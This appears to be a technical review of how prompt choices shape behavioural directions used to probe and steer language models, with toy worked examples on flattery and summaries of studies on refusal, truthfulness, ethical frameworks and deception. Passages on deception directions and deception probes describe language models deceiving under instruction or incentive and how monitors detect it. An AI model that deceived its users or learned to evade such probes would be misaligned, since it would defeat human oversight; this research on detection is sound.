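# Choosing Prompts to Estimate a Behavioural Direction in a Language Model

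## How prompts are turned into a direction

A behavioural direction is a vector in a language model's internal space that researchers treat as representing a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. They use it for probing, which means reading from the model's internal state whether the behaviour is present. They also use it for steering, which means pushing that state along the direction while the model writes, to strengthen or weaken the behaviour without retraining. Researchers estimate the direction by running a chosen set of prompts through the model, recording its internal states and reducing the recordings to one vector. A different set of prompts would give a different vector, sometimes a very different one.

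### Activations and contrastive pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called the token's activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines an activation as the sum of the token's input embedding and everything the layers so far have added. A token's activation can contain information from all the text before it, so researchers often use only the last token's activation, taken at one layer near the middle of the stack.

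An elicitation prompt is one that a researcher runs through the model to obtain activations with or without the behaviour. Most methods use contrastive pairs, which are two prompts, or two answers to one prompt, that should differ only in the behaviour. The approach dates from *Activation Addition* (2023), in which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of its opposite. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead of one to average out the noise.

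Take flattery. A user shows the model a poem and asks for an opinion; one answer gushes, the other is candid. Three more pairs do the same for a business plan, an essay and a photograph. Suppose that activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, with these invented values at the last token of each answer:

| Pair | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | (9, 7) | (5, 5) | (4, 2) |
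| Business plan | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Essay | (6, 6) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Photograph | (8, 4) | (2, 4) | (6, 0) |
| Mean | (7, 5) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) |

### Three directions from the same eight activations

The simplest estimate is the difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ is the mean activation of the negative ones. Here v = (7, 5) − (3, 3) = (4, 2). When each positive example is paired with its own negative, v equals the mean of the paired differences. Shuffling the candid answers among the pairs would therefore not change the direction, as Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

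To use a direction as a detector, we multiply it with an activation coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The direction (4, 2) gives the flattering answer about the business plan a score of 26 and the candid answer about the poem a score of 30, but the flattering answer should score higher. The order is wrong because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together within each group, whatever the answer's tone, and the difference of means doesn't account for that pattern.

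Linear discriminant analysis does. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, the matrix that records how activations vary around their own group's mean:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the example each coordinate has a within-class variance of 2.5, and the covariance between the two is 1.5. (These figures divide by all eight activations; another divisor would change the length of w and leave its direction alone.) The inverse of Σ has 0.625 on its diagonal and −0.375 off it, so

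w = (0.625 × 4 − 0.375 × 2, −0.375 × 4 + 0.625 × 2) = (1.75, −0.25).

The weight on the second coordinate has changed sign. Flattering answers have a higher second coordinate on average, but the discriminant subtracts a little of it because this cancels some of the shared scatter in the first coordinate. All four flattering answers now score 8 or more, and no candid answer scores above 7.5.

A logistic probe models the probability that an activation h comes from a flattering answer as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Fitting adjusts the weights w, which give the direction, and the constant b to make the labels in the sample as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Marks and Tegmark proved in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logistic direction is also Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), up to scale. That theorem concerns the whole distribution.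 Sadeghi and Becker note that when a straight line can perfectly split a finite sample, the fitted direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes as the penalty shrinks to zero. For the eight activations above, that direction is (3, −1), which is 45 degrees from the difference of means.

With a few hundred prompts and several thousand coordinates, some flat boundary will almost always separate the sample perfectly, as in the toy example. Σ then has no inverse, and the usual fix is to add a constant λ to its diagonal. This gives (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. In the example, setting λ to the average variance of 2.5 gives a direction proportional to (17, 4), which lies between the difference of means and the direction with λ = 0.

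The angle between the candidate directions varies a good deal in real models. Researchers measure it by its cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that their logistic directions for honesty and compassion were close to the difference of means at every layer. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) predicts that logistic and discriminant directions will differ on tasks where the classes are harder to separate. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 between the difference of means and the discriminant end of their family of directions. The choice of prompts affects a discriminant direction in two ways, because the same prompts are used to compute both the means and the scatter.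 Using four pairs that were all about poems, for example, might have left the difference of means unchanged but still changed the direction of w.

### What the difference of means is best at

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give the difference of means a formal justification. Suppose one wants a single vector v that, added to each negative activation h₋, lands as close as possible to its positive partner h₊. Measure the miss by the expected squared distance:

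L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The gradient of L with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h₊ − h₋), which is zero only at v = E(h₊ − h₋). Because L is convex, that point is the minimum, so the mean of the paired differences is the best constant shift.

In the example the vector (4, 2) misses by an average squared distance of 4. The other directions do worse even at their most favourable length:

| Direction | Angle to the difference of means | Smallest mean squared miss |
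|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (4, 2) | 0° | 4 |
| Discriminant, (1.75, −0.25) | 35° | 10.5 |
| Logistic probe with vanishing penalty, (3, −1) | 45° | 14 |

The theorem is correct, but it uses distance between activations, which counts every coordinate equally, including any that don't affect what the model writes. It also doesn't account for flaws in the pairs. Suppose the flattering answers were all longer than the candid ones, and length alone raised the second coordinate by 2. Flattery itself would then contribute (4, 0), but the least-squares answer would still be (4, 2). Adding more pairs with the same flaw would not correct the error.

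### Steering and its strength

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. With v = (4, 2) and α = 1, the candid activation for the business plan moves from (1, 1) to (5, 3), which is exactly where its flattering partner is. The candid activation for the essay moves from (4, 2) to (8, 4), but its partner is at (6, 6), so one fixed shift cannot reach the flattering partner for every prompt.

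A strength of 1 means different things in different experiments, so comparing strengths between papers is of little use without converting the units. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the directions for seven behaviours to the same length within a layer before applying the strength α. Herbster and colleagues set the length so that α = 1 covers the distance between the two class means along the direction. Sadeghi and Becker scale the push by the length of the activation it is applied to.

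### Scoring success

Steering success is the measured change in the behaviour, on a stated metric and set of prompts. The metric that takes the least compute uses questions with two fixed answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. A model assigns each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before converting scores to probabilities. Braun subtracts the logit of the other answer from that of the answer showing the behaviour, which gives the log-odds between them, and defines the effect on a prompt as how much steering changes this difference. Raj instead converts the two logits into a probability for the answer showing the behaviour. The conversion matters because the same rise in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. A rise of 1.5 lifts the probability from 27% to 62% if the log-odds start at −1, but only from 95% to 99% if they start at 3.

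The alternative is to let the model write freely and have another language model judge the text. Herbster and colleagues had a judge rate the trait from 0 to 100 and rate coherence separately, since strong steering can produce text that shows the trait clearly but is incoherent. Free-form text is closer to how people use these models, and judging it can change which method ranks higher. In Im and Li's experiments on Llama 2, the difference of means gave the desired answer a higher average probability than a classifier's direction did on all seven behaviours. On free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored, the classifier's direction did better on three of the seven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the gap between positive and negative steering was 7.58 points for the classifier and 2.28 for the difference of means.

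Averages also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering towards flattery changes the log-odds on four prompts by +2.0, +1.5, +0.9 and −0.8, the mean is +0.9, but the fourth prompt is anti-steerable, meaning that steering made the flattering answer less likely. Braun tested 36 behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that about a third of all samples were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Im and Li's results suggest that some of these are samples where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. On such questions, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector moves negative examples towards positive ones, so there is no reason to expect it to help an example that is already positive.

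Some of this variation may come from the model, in which case no choice of prompts will remove it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that overlapping concepts give each sample its own local geometry, so when two vectors are at nearly the same angle to the target, one can succeed on an input where the other fails.

### The choices that come before the estimate

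Every formula above takes activations as input, so the researcher has already chosen the topics and wording of the prompts. The choice of topics also sets the target population, which is the distribution of prompts for which the direction is supposed to hold. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing as well as in the intended concept, and the difference of means includes all of these differences.

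The researcher must also decide how to elicit the behaviour. A prompt can instruct the model to flatter, show it examples of flattery, or end with a flattering answer. Braun built directions from seven combinations of these methods, using the same datasets for each. The cosine similarities between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular, but no prompt type produced directions that clearly steered better on average.

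Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found instead that the source text mattered a great deal. They compared activations from prompts alone, prompts with answers, and answers alone, across three models and targets that included flattery. Taking the activation at the last token of a prompt with no answer gave an average success rate of 48%. Averaging over the tokens of an answer without its prompt gave 20%, even though the answer showed the behaviour. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different methods. Braun measured answer logits in one model, at one layer and one strength, and never used answers without their questions. Ye and colleagues judged free text and searched over layers and strengths for each condition.

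The last choice is the number of prompts, which affects how much the direction would change with a new set of prompts. Herbster and colleagues used 50 training scenarios per trait, Braun used 250 pairs, and Raj used 900 examples for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

Researchers sometimes make these choices after seeing how well steering works. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used a set of prompts only if a trial run had shown that steering changed the intended behaviour on them, and by at least 1.5 times its largest effect on any other behaviour. The screen did not use the cross-behaviour results that the study later reported, which protects those results from direct selection, but it still favours prompts on which steering works. Each of Ye and colleagues' success rates is the best score from a search over layers and strengths, and the highest of many noisy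 scores tends to overstate how well the chosen setting works.

Statisticians have long studied how to choose observations and how using the data to select a result affects that result. Few researchers have applied this theory to steering prompts, so extending it to them involves inference as well as proof. Two questions need answers. How do the topic, wording, format and number of prompts affect the estimated direction? And when researchers choose prompts, vectors or settings based on results they have already seen, how much of the reported success would hold on new prompts?

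## Which prompts the direction is supposed to represent

A difference of means is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on where the prompts come from. Let Q be a prompt distribution: a rule that generates positive and negative elicitation prompts, including their topics, their wording and their way of eliciting the behaviour. For a given model, layer and token position, define

δ(Q) = E_Q[h₊] − E_Q[h₋]

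where h₊ and h₋ are the activations on positive and negative prompts. This is the difference of means that a researcher would get from an unlimited supply of prompts from Q. The target population, P, is also a distribution, so it has its own value δ(P), and that is the vector the researcher wants. Nothing guarantees that the two are equal.

### Random error and the population gap

The error of an estimate v̂ has two parts:

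v̂ − δ(P) = [v̂ − δ(Q)] + [δ(Q) − δ(P)]

The first bracket is random error, which comes from having a finite sample. The second is the population gap, which comes from sampling the wrong distribution. If the n pairs are independent draws from Q, random error averages to zero over repeated samples. The cross term then drops out of the expected squared error:

E‖v̂ − δ(P)‖² = T/n + ‖δ(Q) − δ(P)‖²

Here T is the variance of the paired differences, added up over all coordinates. Only the first term contains n.

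Take the four flattery pairs about a poem, a business plan, an essay and a photograph, whose mean difference was (4, 2). Treat that as δ(Q) for pairs about users' own work, with T = 4, the scatter of those four differences. Now suppose that users' work accounts for only half of the target population. In the other half a user states something false and the model either agrees or corrects it, and the mean difference there is (0, 4). Then

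δ(P) = ½(4, 2) + ½(0, 4) = (2, 3)

and the gap is (2, −1), which has a squared length of 5.

| Pairs, all about users' work | Random error | Population gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |

With 400 pairs, the researcher precisely estimates a vector that is 30 degrees away from the right one. Twenty pairs of each kind would reduce the expected squared error to 0.1, if the pairs about false statements vary as much as the others. The averaging works because both members of a pair share a topic. If false statements were more common among the positive prompts than among the negative ones, δ would also include the difference between topics, which is why researchers balance such nuisance attributes.

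Both kinds of error show up in real models. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared directions from several types of prompt for the same behaviours. With 5 to 30 random training samples, directions from one prompt type varied so much that they hid the differences between types. With 200 to 500 samples, directions from the same type had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while the similarity between types was in some cases as low as 0.07. Overlapping samples may account for part of the agreement within each type, since two random draws of 500 from a dataset of 1,000 share about 250 samples. Even so, random error this small can't explain a similarity of 0.07 between types.

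A stricter check for random error uses two samples that don't overlap. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the topics in half, estimates a direction from each half and measures how well the two directions agree. But both halves come from the same Q, so the directions can agree perfectly and still be far from δ(P).

### The argument against a single true direction

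Researchers often write of "the refusal direction" or "the truth direction", as if the model contained only one and the prompts were just a way to find it. This usage is supported by the linear representation hypothesis, whose key prediction Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* as a single global direction for each atomic feature. They also warn that success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence for a global direction, because a smooth function looks linear over any small enough region.

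The argument that a named behaviour has no single true direction rests on three premises:

1. The name of a behaviour doesn't fix a prompt distribution.
2. Reasonable distributions for the same behaviour have different values of δ(Q), so collecting more prompts from each would not make them agree.
3. The model's outputs don't single out one of these vectors as the real one.

If all three hold, "the deception direction" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the prompts. The model could still represent deception in some richer way. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests that representations change with context but the relations among them stay consistent, which keeps concepts stable.

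A model can deceive because it is instructed to or because a scenario gives it a reason to, and it can do so by inventing a fact or leaving one out. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built one set of prompts with instructions to deceive and another with only an incentive, and estimated directions from each in Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over the response tokens, the two directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random vectors. A cosine of 0.52 means that about half of each vector's squared length is shared, if their unshared parts are perpendicular. At the last token of the prompt the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01, so the similarity also depends on where one reads the activations.

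Some features of Q matter much more than others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied four choices in training deception probes and measured how much each contributed to the variation in their performance. The pair of instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variance, while the dataset of facts the model discussed explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. On these figures, a researcher who collects more facts but keeps one pair of instructions would miss the main source of variation. However, these results measure how well probes detect deception, and differences in performance may not correspond to the angles between the probes' directions.

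### Seven prompt types for 36 behaviours

Braun's thesis has the most systematic comparison of prompt types. Its seven types add an instruction, five worked examples, a "prefilled" answer at the end of the prompt, or some combination of these to the question. Braun left out the bare question because it has no positive and negative versions. For each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, he estimated a direction from 250 training samples at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other samples.

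| Prompt types compared | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Types with a prefilled answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Types without a prefilled answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Prefilled types that add an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Braun's explanation for the low cosines between prefilled and other types is that choosing an answer and continuing after one require different computations.

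The average effects were much more alike than the directions. Every type raised the log-odds of the intended answer on average, but steering moved 29% to 43% of test samples the wrong way, depending on the type. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, and for many pairs of types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. On the six most steerable datasets, the mean rise in log-odds was between 2.12 and 3.15. On the six least steerable, some types had a negative mean effect, and about half of samples moved the wrong way.

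From this, Braun concludes that the prompt types give "alternative linear approximations" of one nonlinear behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix a behaviour that the model doesn't represent linearly. The experiment only partly supports these conclusions. All seven types used the same underlying questions, so he varied how he elicited the behaviour but not the topics. Every test question was also in the prefilled format, and he acknowledges that this may favour directions from prefilled prompts.

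Braun also found that the samples one direction steered well were often not the ones another steered well. Across samples, the effects of the direction from examples alone were negatively correlated with those of many other types. Two directions can therefore have the same average effect on one test set while helping different prompts, and their averages could differ on a population with a different mix of prompts. Braun did not test this, but it follows from the arithmetic of averages, so similar average effects do not show that two directions are interchangeable.

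### Answer letters and tokens

Tan and colleagues had already found one source of this variation. They studied 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using questions with options labelled A and B. If the positive answer were always A, the difference of means would also contain whatever separates the letter A from the letter B. The standard remedy is to put the positive answer at A in half the pairs and at B in the other half. If the behaviour contributes b and the letter contributes t, the mean difference is b + t for pairs with the positive answer at A and b − t for pairs with it at B, so the average is b.

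Tan and colleagues balanced their training data in this way, and did the same for "Yes" and "No". Steering still worked better when the positive answer had a particular letter or word. For one corrigibility dataset the better letter was B, and for a dataset about the model's self-awareness it was A. Steering also tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation between samples in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

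Balancing Q removes the letter's average contribution from the vector, but the model may still respond differently to that vector depending on whether the positive answer is A or B. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds when the positive answer is B and subtracts 0.5 when it is A. The mean effect on a balanced test set would be +0.75, which matches neither format, and the effect on a population where the positive answer is always A would be −0.5. The definition of the target population therefore has to specify the format of the question as well as its subject.

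### Do reasonable prompt sets converge?

Some evidence supports the view that the disagreements come from poor or narrow prompts, and that all reasonable prompt sets would lead to one direction if researchers removed the differences between them. When Luikham removed the component that separated the instructed setting from the spontaneous one, the cosine between the two deception directions rose. Directions from either setting could also induce and suppress deception in the other. Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to their test prompts, and found that datasets that were steerable under the original prompts usually stayed steerable. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average after it.

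The evidence for this reply is strongest for truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model had a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models had more consistent ones. It also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this kind of generalisation depends heavily on the layer. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

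For simple facts, probes from later layers also resembled one another, as expected if the direction stabilises in those layers. The resemblance was weaker for arithmetic and for counting tasks that involved long lists of cities. Instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and could improve how well probes transferred to factual tasks. The results from Poulis and colleagues therefore support the reply to a limited extent, most strongly for simple facts from the middle layers onwards.

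One kind of agreement is not evidence for the reply at all. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed, for each of eight neutral contexts, the direction that most promoted words related to a concept. In most of the models tested, directions for the same concept had cosines below 0.2, and a direction from one context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment in another. Suppose that any two contexts have a cosine of exactly c = 0.2. The average over m contexts and the average over m others then have a cosine of

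mc / (1 + (m − 1)c)

which is 0.67 for m = 8 and 0.96 for m = 100. The averages converge because both estimate the same δ(Q). Yet the average over 100 contexts has a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction for any one of them. Two large samples from one distribution will agree whether or not a true direction exists, so the test has to use distributions that differ.

Averaging directions across models has a similar problem, because if every model received the same prompts, any bias in those prompts would survive the averaging. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) maps directions from several models into shared coordinates, averages them and reconstructs the result in a model for which it used no examples of the behaviour. If the reconstruction works, it is good evidence that different models organise behaviours in similar ways.

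On balance, a moderate form of the second premise holds for most behaviours that researchers have tested. Directions estimated from different prompt sets for the same behaviour often share a component well above chance, but they also differ by more than random error. Someone who thinks the behaviour has a single direction could argue that the shared component is the true direction and the rest is contamination.

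### Vectors for competing behaviours

That defence assumes that the shared component is specific to the behaviour. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, devised a way to check such assumptions, which they call the competing-target test. They applied it to two ethical theories: Kantian deontology, on which an act is right or wrong according to the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, on which only the resulting welfare counts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B, and the test has five steps:

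1. Record the activation at the last token of a moral dilemma under a neutral instruction, which asks only for a decision and its reasons. Record it again under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, with a definition. The mean difference over many dilemmas gives the Kantian vector v_K, and the same procedure with utilitarianism gives v_U.
2. Steer the model with each vector on dilemmas that played no part in building them.
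3. Have a judge model score every response from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. The rubric has six points, so one point is worth 1/6.
4. Compare the two vectors on the same score. Specificity is the advantage of v_K over v_U on the Kantian score, averaged with the advantage of v_U over v_K on the utilitarian score.
5. Calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound for specificity. If it is below 1/12, or half a rubric point, the difference between the vectors is too small to be useful.

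Steering experiments usually use a random vector as the control, but a random vector can't capture the general effect of asking for an ethical theory. Comparing against the competing vector cancels this effect if it is equally strong in both vectors. If it is stronger in one, the two comparisons in step 4 are biased in opposite directions, and averaging them removes most of the bias.

Xu and Sun also used prompting as a positive control, to show that the models could use the frameworks and that the judge could tell them apart. Asking for one framework moved its score relative to the other's by 0.74 to 0.98 points, depending on the model and the instruction. The vectors' effect fell below the margin in every model for all six combinations of estimation method and positive strength, and the largest upper bound was 0.05. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical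 responses in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen, a comparison that doesn't depend on any judge.

The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the shared component and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the specific one. If v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1), then s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1), so d has 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. For vectors of equal length with cosine c, the share is (1 − c)/2. The real vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, which put 5% to 8% of the squared length in d.

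The shared component was close to the direction for a generic instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It also had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the component shared by requests for an economic perspective and requests for a legal one. Xu and Sun conclude that most of each vector represents a request to apply some framework. The shared component is not quite neutral, since adding it alone moved responses towards the Kantian side.

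To check that the test could be passed, they repeated it with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The vectors in both columns below are at twice their natural length, well above the strengths used in the main test.

| | Kantian and utilitarian | Optimistic and pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Specificity of the vectors | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
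| Selectivity of prompting | 0.74 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

The tone vectors passed in all three models. The ethical pair reached the margin only in OLMo, where both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more so, and the quality of the text fell. A pair built from instructions that only named the framework also reached the margin in OLMo at its natural length, as did one pair at a later layer in Llama. In these exceptions, the effect was much smaller than that of prompting.

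The models are all fairly small, and the main test used only eight held-out dilemmas, though 24 more gave the same result for the main configuration. A second judge from another model family reached the same classifications, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34). The finding that the vectors are nearly interchangeable is therefore better supported than any exact figure for how Kantian a response was.

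The negative examples define the direction as much as the positive ones do. If a researcher keeps the Kantian prompts but replaces the neutral ones with utilitarian prompts, the difference of means changes from v_K to v_K − v_U = 2d. In the toy example, the vector changes from (4, 1) to (0, 2), and the cosine between the two is 0.24. The measured cosines between the framework vectors imply a similar value, 0.22 to 0.28. Both vectors could reasonably be called "the Kantian direction". The one computed with utilitarian negatives separates the frameworks better, and at higher strengths it recovered 25% to 40% of prompting's selectivity before the text deteriorated too far.

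This also weakens the case for a single true direction. If every prompt set for a behaviour contrasts an instruction with a neutral request, the component shared by the resulting directions will include the effect of receiving an instruction. Averaging over more such sets would strengthen that effect along with the behaviour. This is an inference from Xu and Sun's result, since they compared competing frameworks, not many prompt sets for one framework.

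### What the model's outputs can settle

The third premise was that outputs don't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce some observable difference. Let o(h) be the logits that the model computes from an activation h, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of their rates of change with respect to each coordinate of h. For a small steering strength α,

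o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If a nonzero vector v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for any number β. Infinitely many directions therefore have the same effect on the logits as v. If the logits depended only on the first coordinate of our two-coordinate activations, steering with (4, 2), (4, 0) or (4, −30) would produce the same text.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the three assumptions Venkatesh and Kurapath list (that the model is smooth, the prompts are varied and steering can affect the output). J must also have a nontrivial null space. A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the dimension of its activations, so J can have full column rank, and then no direction is exactly inert. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so making two vectors equivalent across a whole population requires the same v₀ to be in the null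 space for every prompt. The proof doesn't establish that such a v₀ exists. The approximation also gets worse as α grows, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the fully nonlinear case open.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the existence of a large null space by showing that activations vary along few dimensions, with an effective rank of 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, J measures which directions affect the logits, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the directions along which activations vary. They also used only 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model.

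Their steering experiments point to the weaker conclusion that classifier scores for traits such as politeness and formality are too coarse to distinguish many directions that affect the logits differently. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering direction barely changed these scores. The mean difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 3B, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. But the added vectors were not in the null space, because they changed the logits. In Llama, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved them slightly further than steering had, 118 against 113.

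That is enough for the third premise in practice, because researchers usually validate a direction with trait scores. δ(Q) itself is still unambiguous, because it is a mean of activations that anyone with access to the model can record, and the estimate will approach it with enough prompts from Q. But researchers can't tell from the scores which part of δ(Q) causes the behaviour, or whether Q was the right distribution. They have to choose Q before collecting any prompts. For flattery, that means deciding how often users will ask about their own work, how often they will state something false, and whether the alternative to a flattering answer is candid or rude.

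## Why detecting a behaviour and steering it favour different prompts

The right prompts also depend on what the direction is for. A monitor has to recognise flattery in an answer that already exists, while a steering vector has to change an answer that the model has not yet written. For detection, a researcher wants a direction w whose score w·h separates the two classes. For steering, the researcher wants a vector v that changes the output when added to h. At a small steering strength α, the change in a behaviour metric is approximately

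αg·v

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of the activation. Labelled activations are enough to work out how well w separates the classes. They don't reveal g, which depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

### A perfect separator that steers backwards

The eight flattery activations from the earlier example show how much the two aims can differ. Suppose the first coordinate reflects praise already in the text, and the second reflects praise the model is about to write. Then only the second affects what the model writes. If each unit increase in the second coordinate raises the log-odds of a flattering answer by 1, then g = (0, 1).

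In the table below, each direction is scaled to length 1 and added with α = 1. Detection is measured by AUROC, the fraction of all possible pairs of one flattering and one candid answer in which the flattering answer scores higher.

| Direction | AUROC | Change in log-odds if g = (0, 1) | Change in log-odds if g = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (1.75, −0.25) | 16/16 | −0.14 | 0.99 |
| Discriminant with λ = 2.5, (17, 4) | 15/16 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
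| Difference of means, (4, 2) | 15/16 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The discriminant ranks every pairing correctly, but adding it makes flattery slightly less likely. If the output depended on the first coordinate instead, the discriminant would be the best of the three to add. The activations are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use the AUROC to determine which case applies.

The discriminant's second weight is negative only because it cancels shared scatter, not because flattering answers have a lower second coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker explain this with a result from neuroimaging that multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of the activations gives back the difference of means, up to scale. In the example, Σw = (4, 2). The difference of means is a more natural vector to add because it describes how the activations differ, whereas the discriminant gives weights for reading them.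 But the difference of means can still be mostly useless for steering, as when g = (0, 1) and its larger coordinate has no effect.

### Probing and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models show the same split, using the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed directions from the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which moves from the discriminant to the difference of means as λ grows. They tried 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and added the difference of means itself as the end point.

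A direction can appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words.

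Detection worked best at or near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. The table shows each direction's steering effect divided by that of the difference of means.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, matched texts |
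|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

The last column comes from a control for the choice of texts. In the main sentiment runs, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts were the first 24 words followed by the start of a verdict. In the control, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts. The direction at λ = τ then lost most of its steering effect relative to the difference of means. The advantage of intermediate directions over the difference of means disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the ratio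 of 1.30 is mostly due to a weaker difference of means, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the prompts no longer included an instruction.

Steering still peaked closer to the difference of means than detection did in all six matched combinations. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the main comparison was repeated at ten layers. The size of the gap depended on the concept, the layer and the texts.

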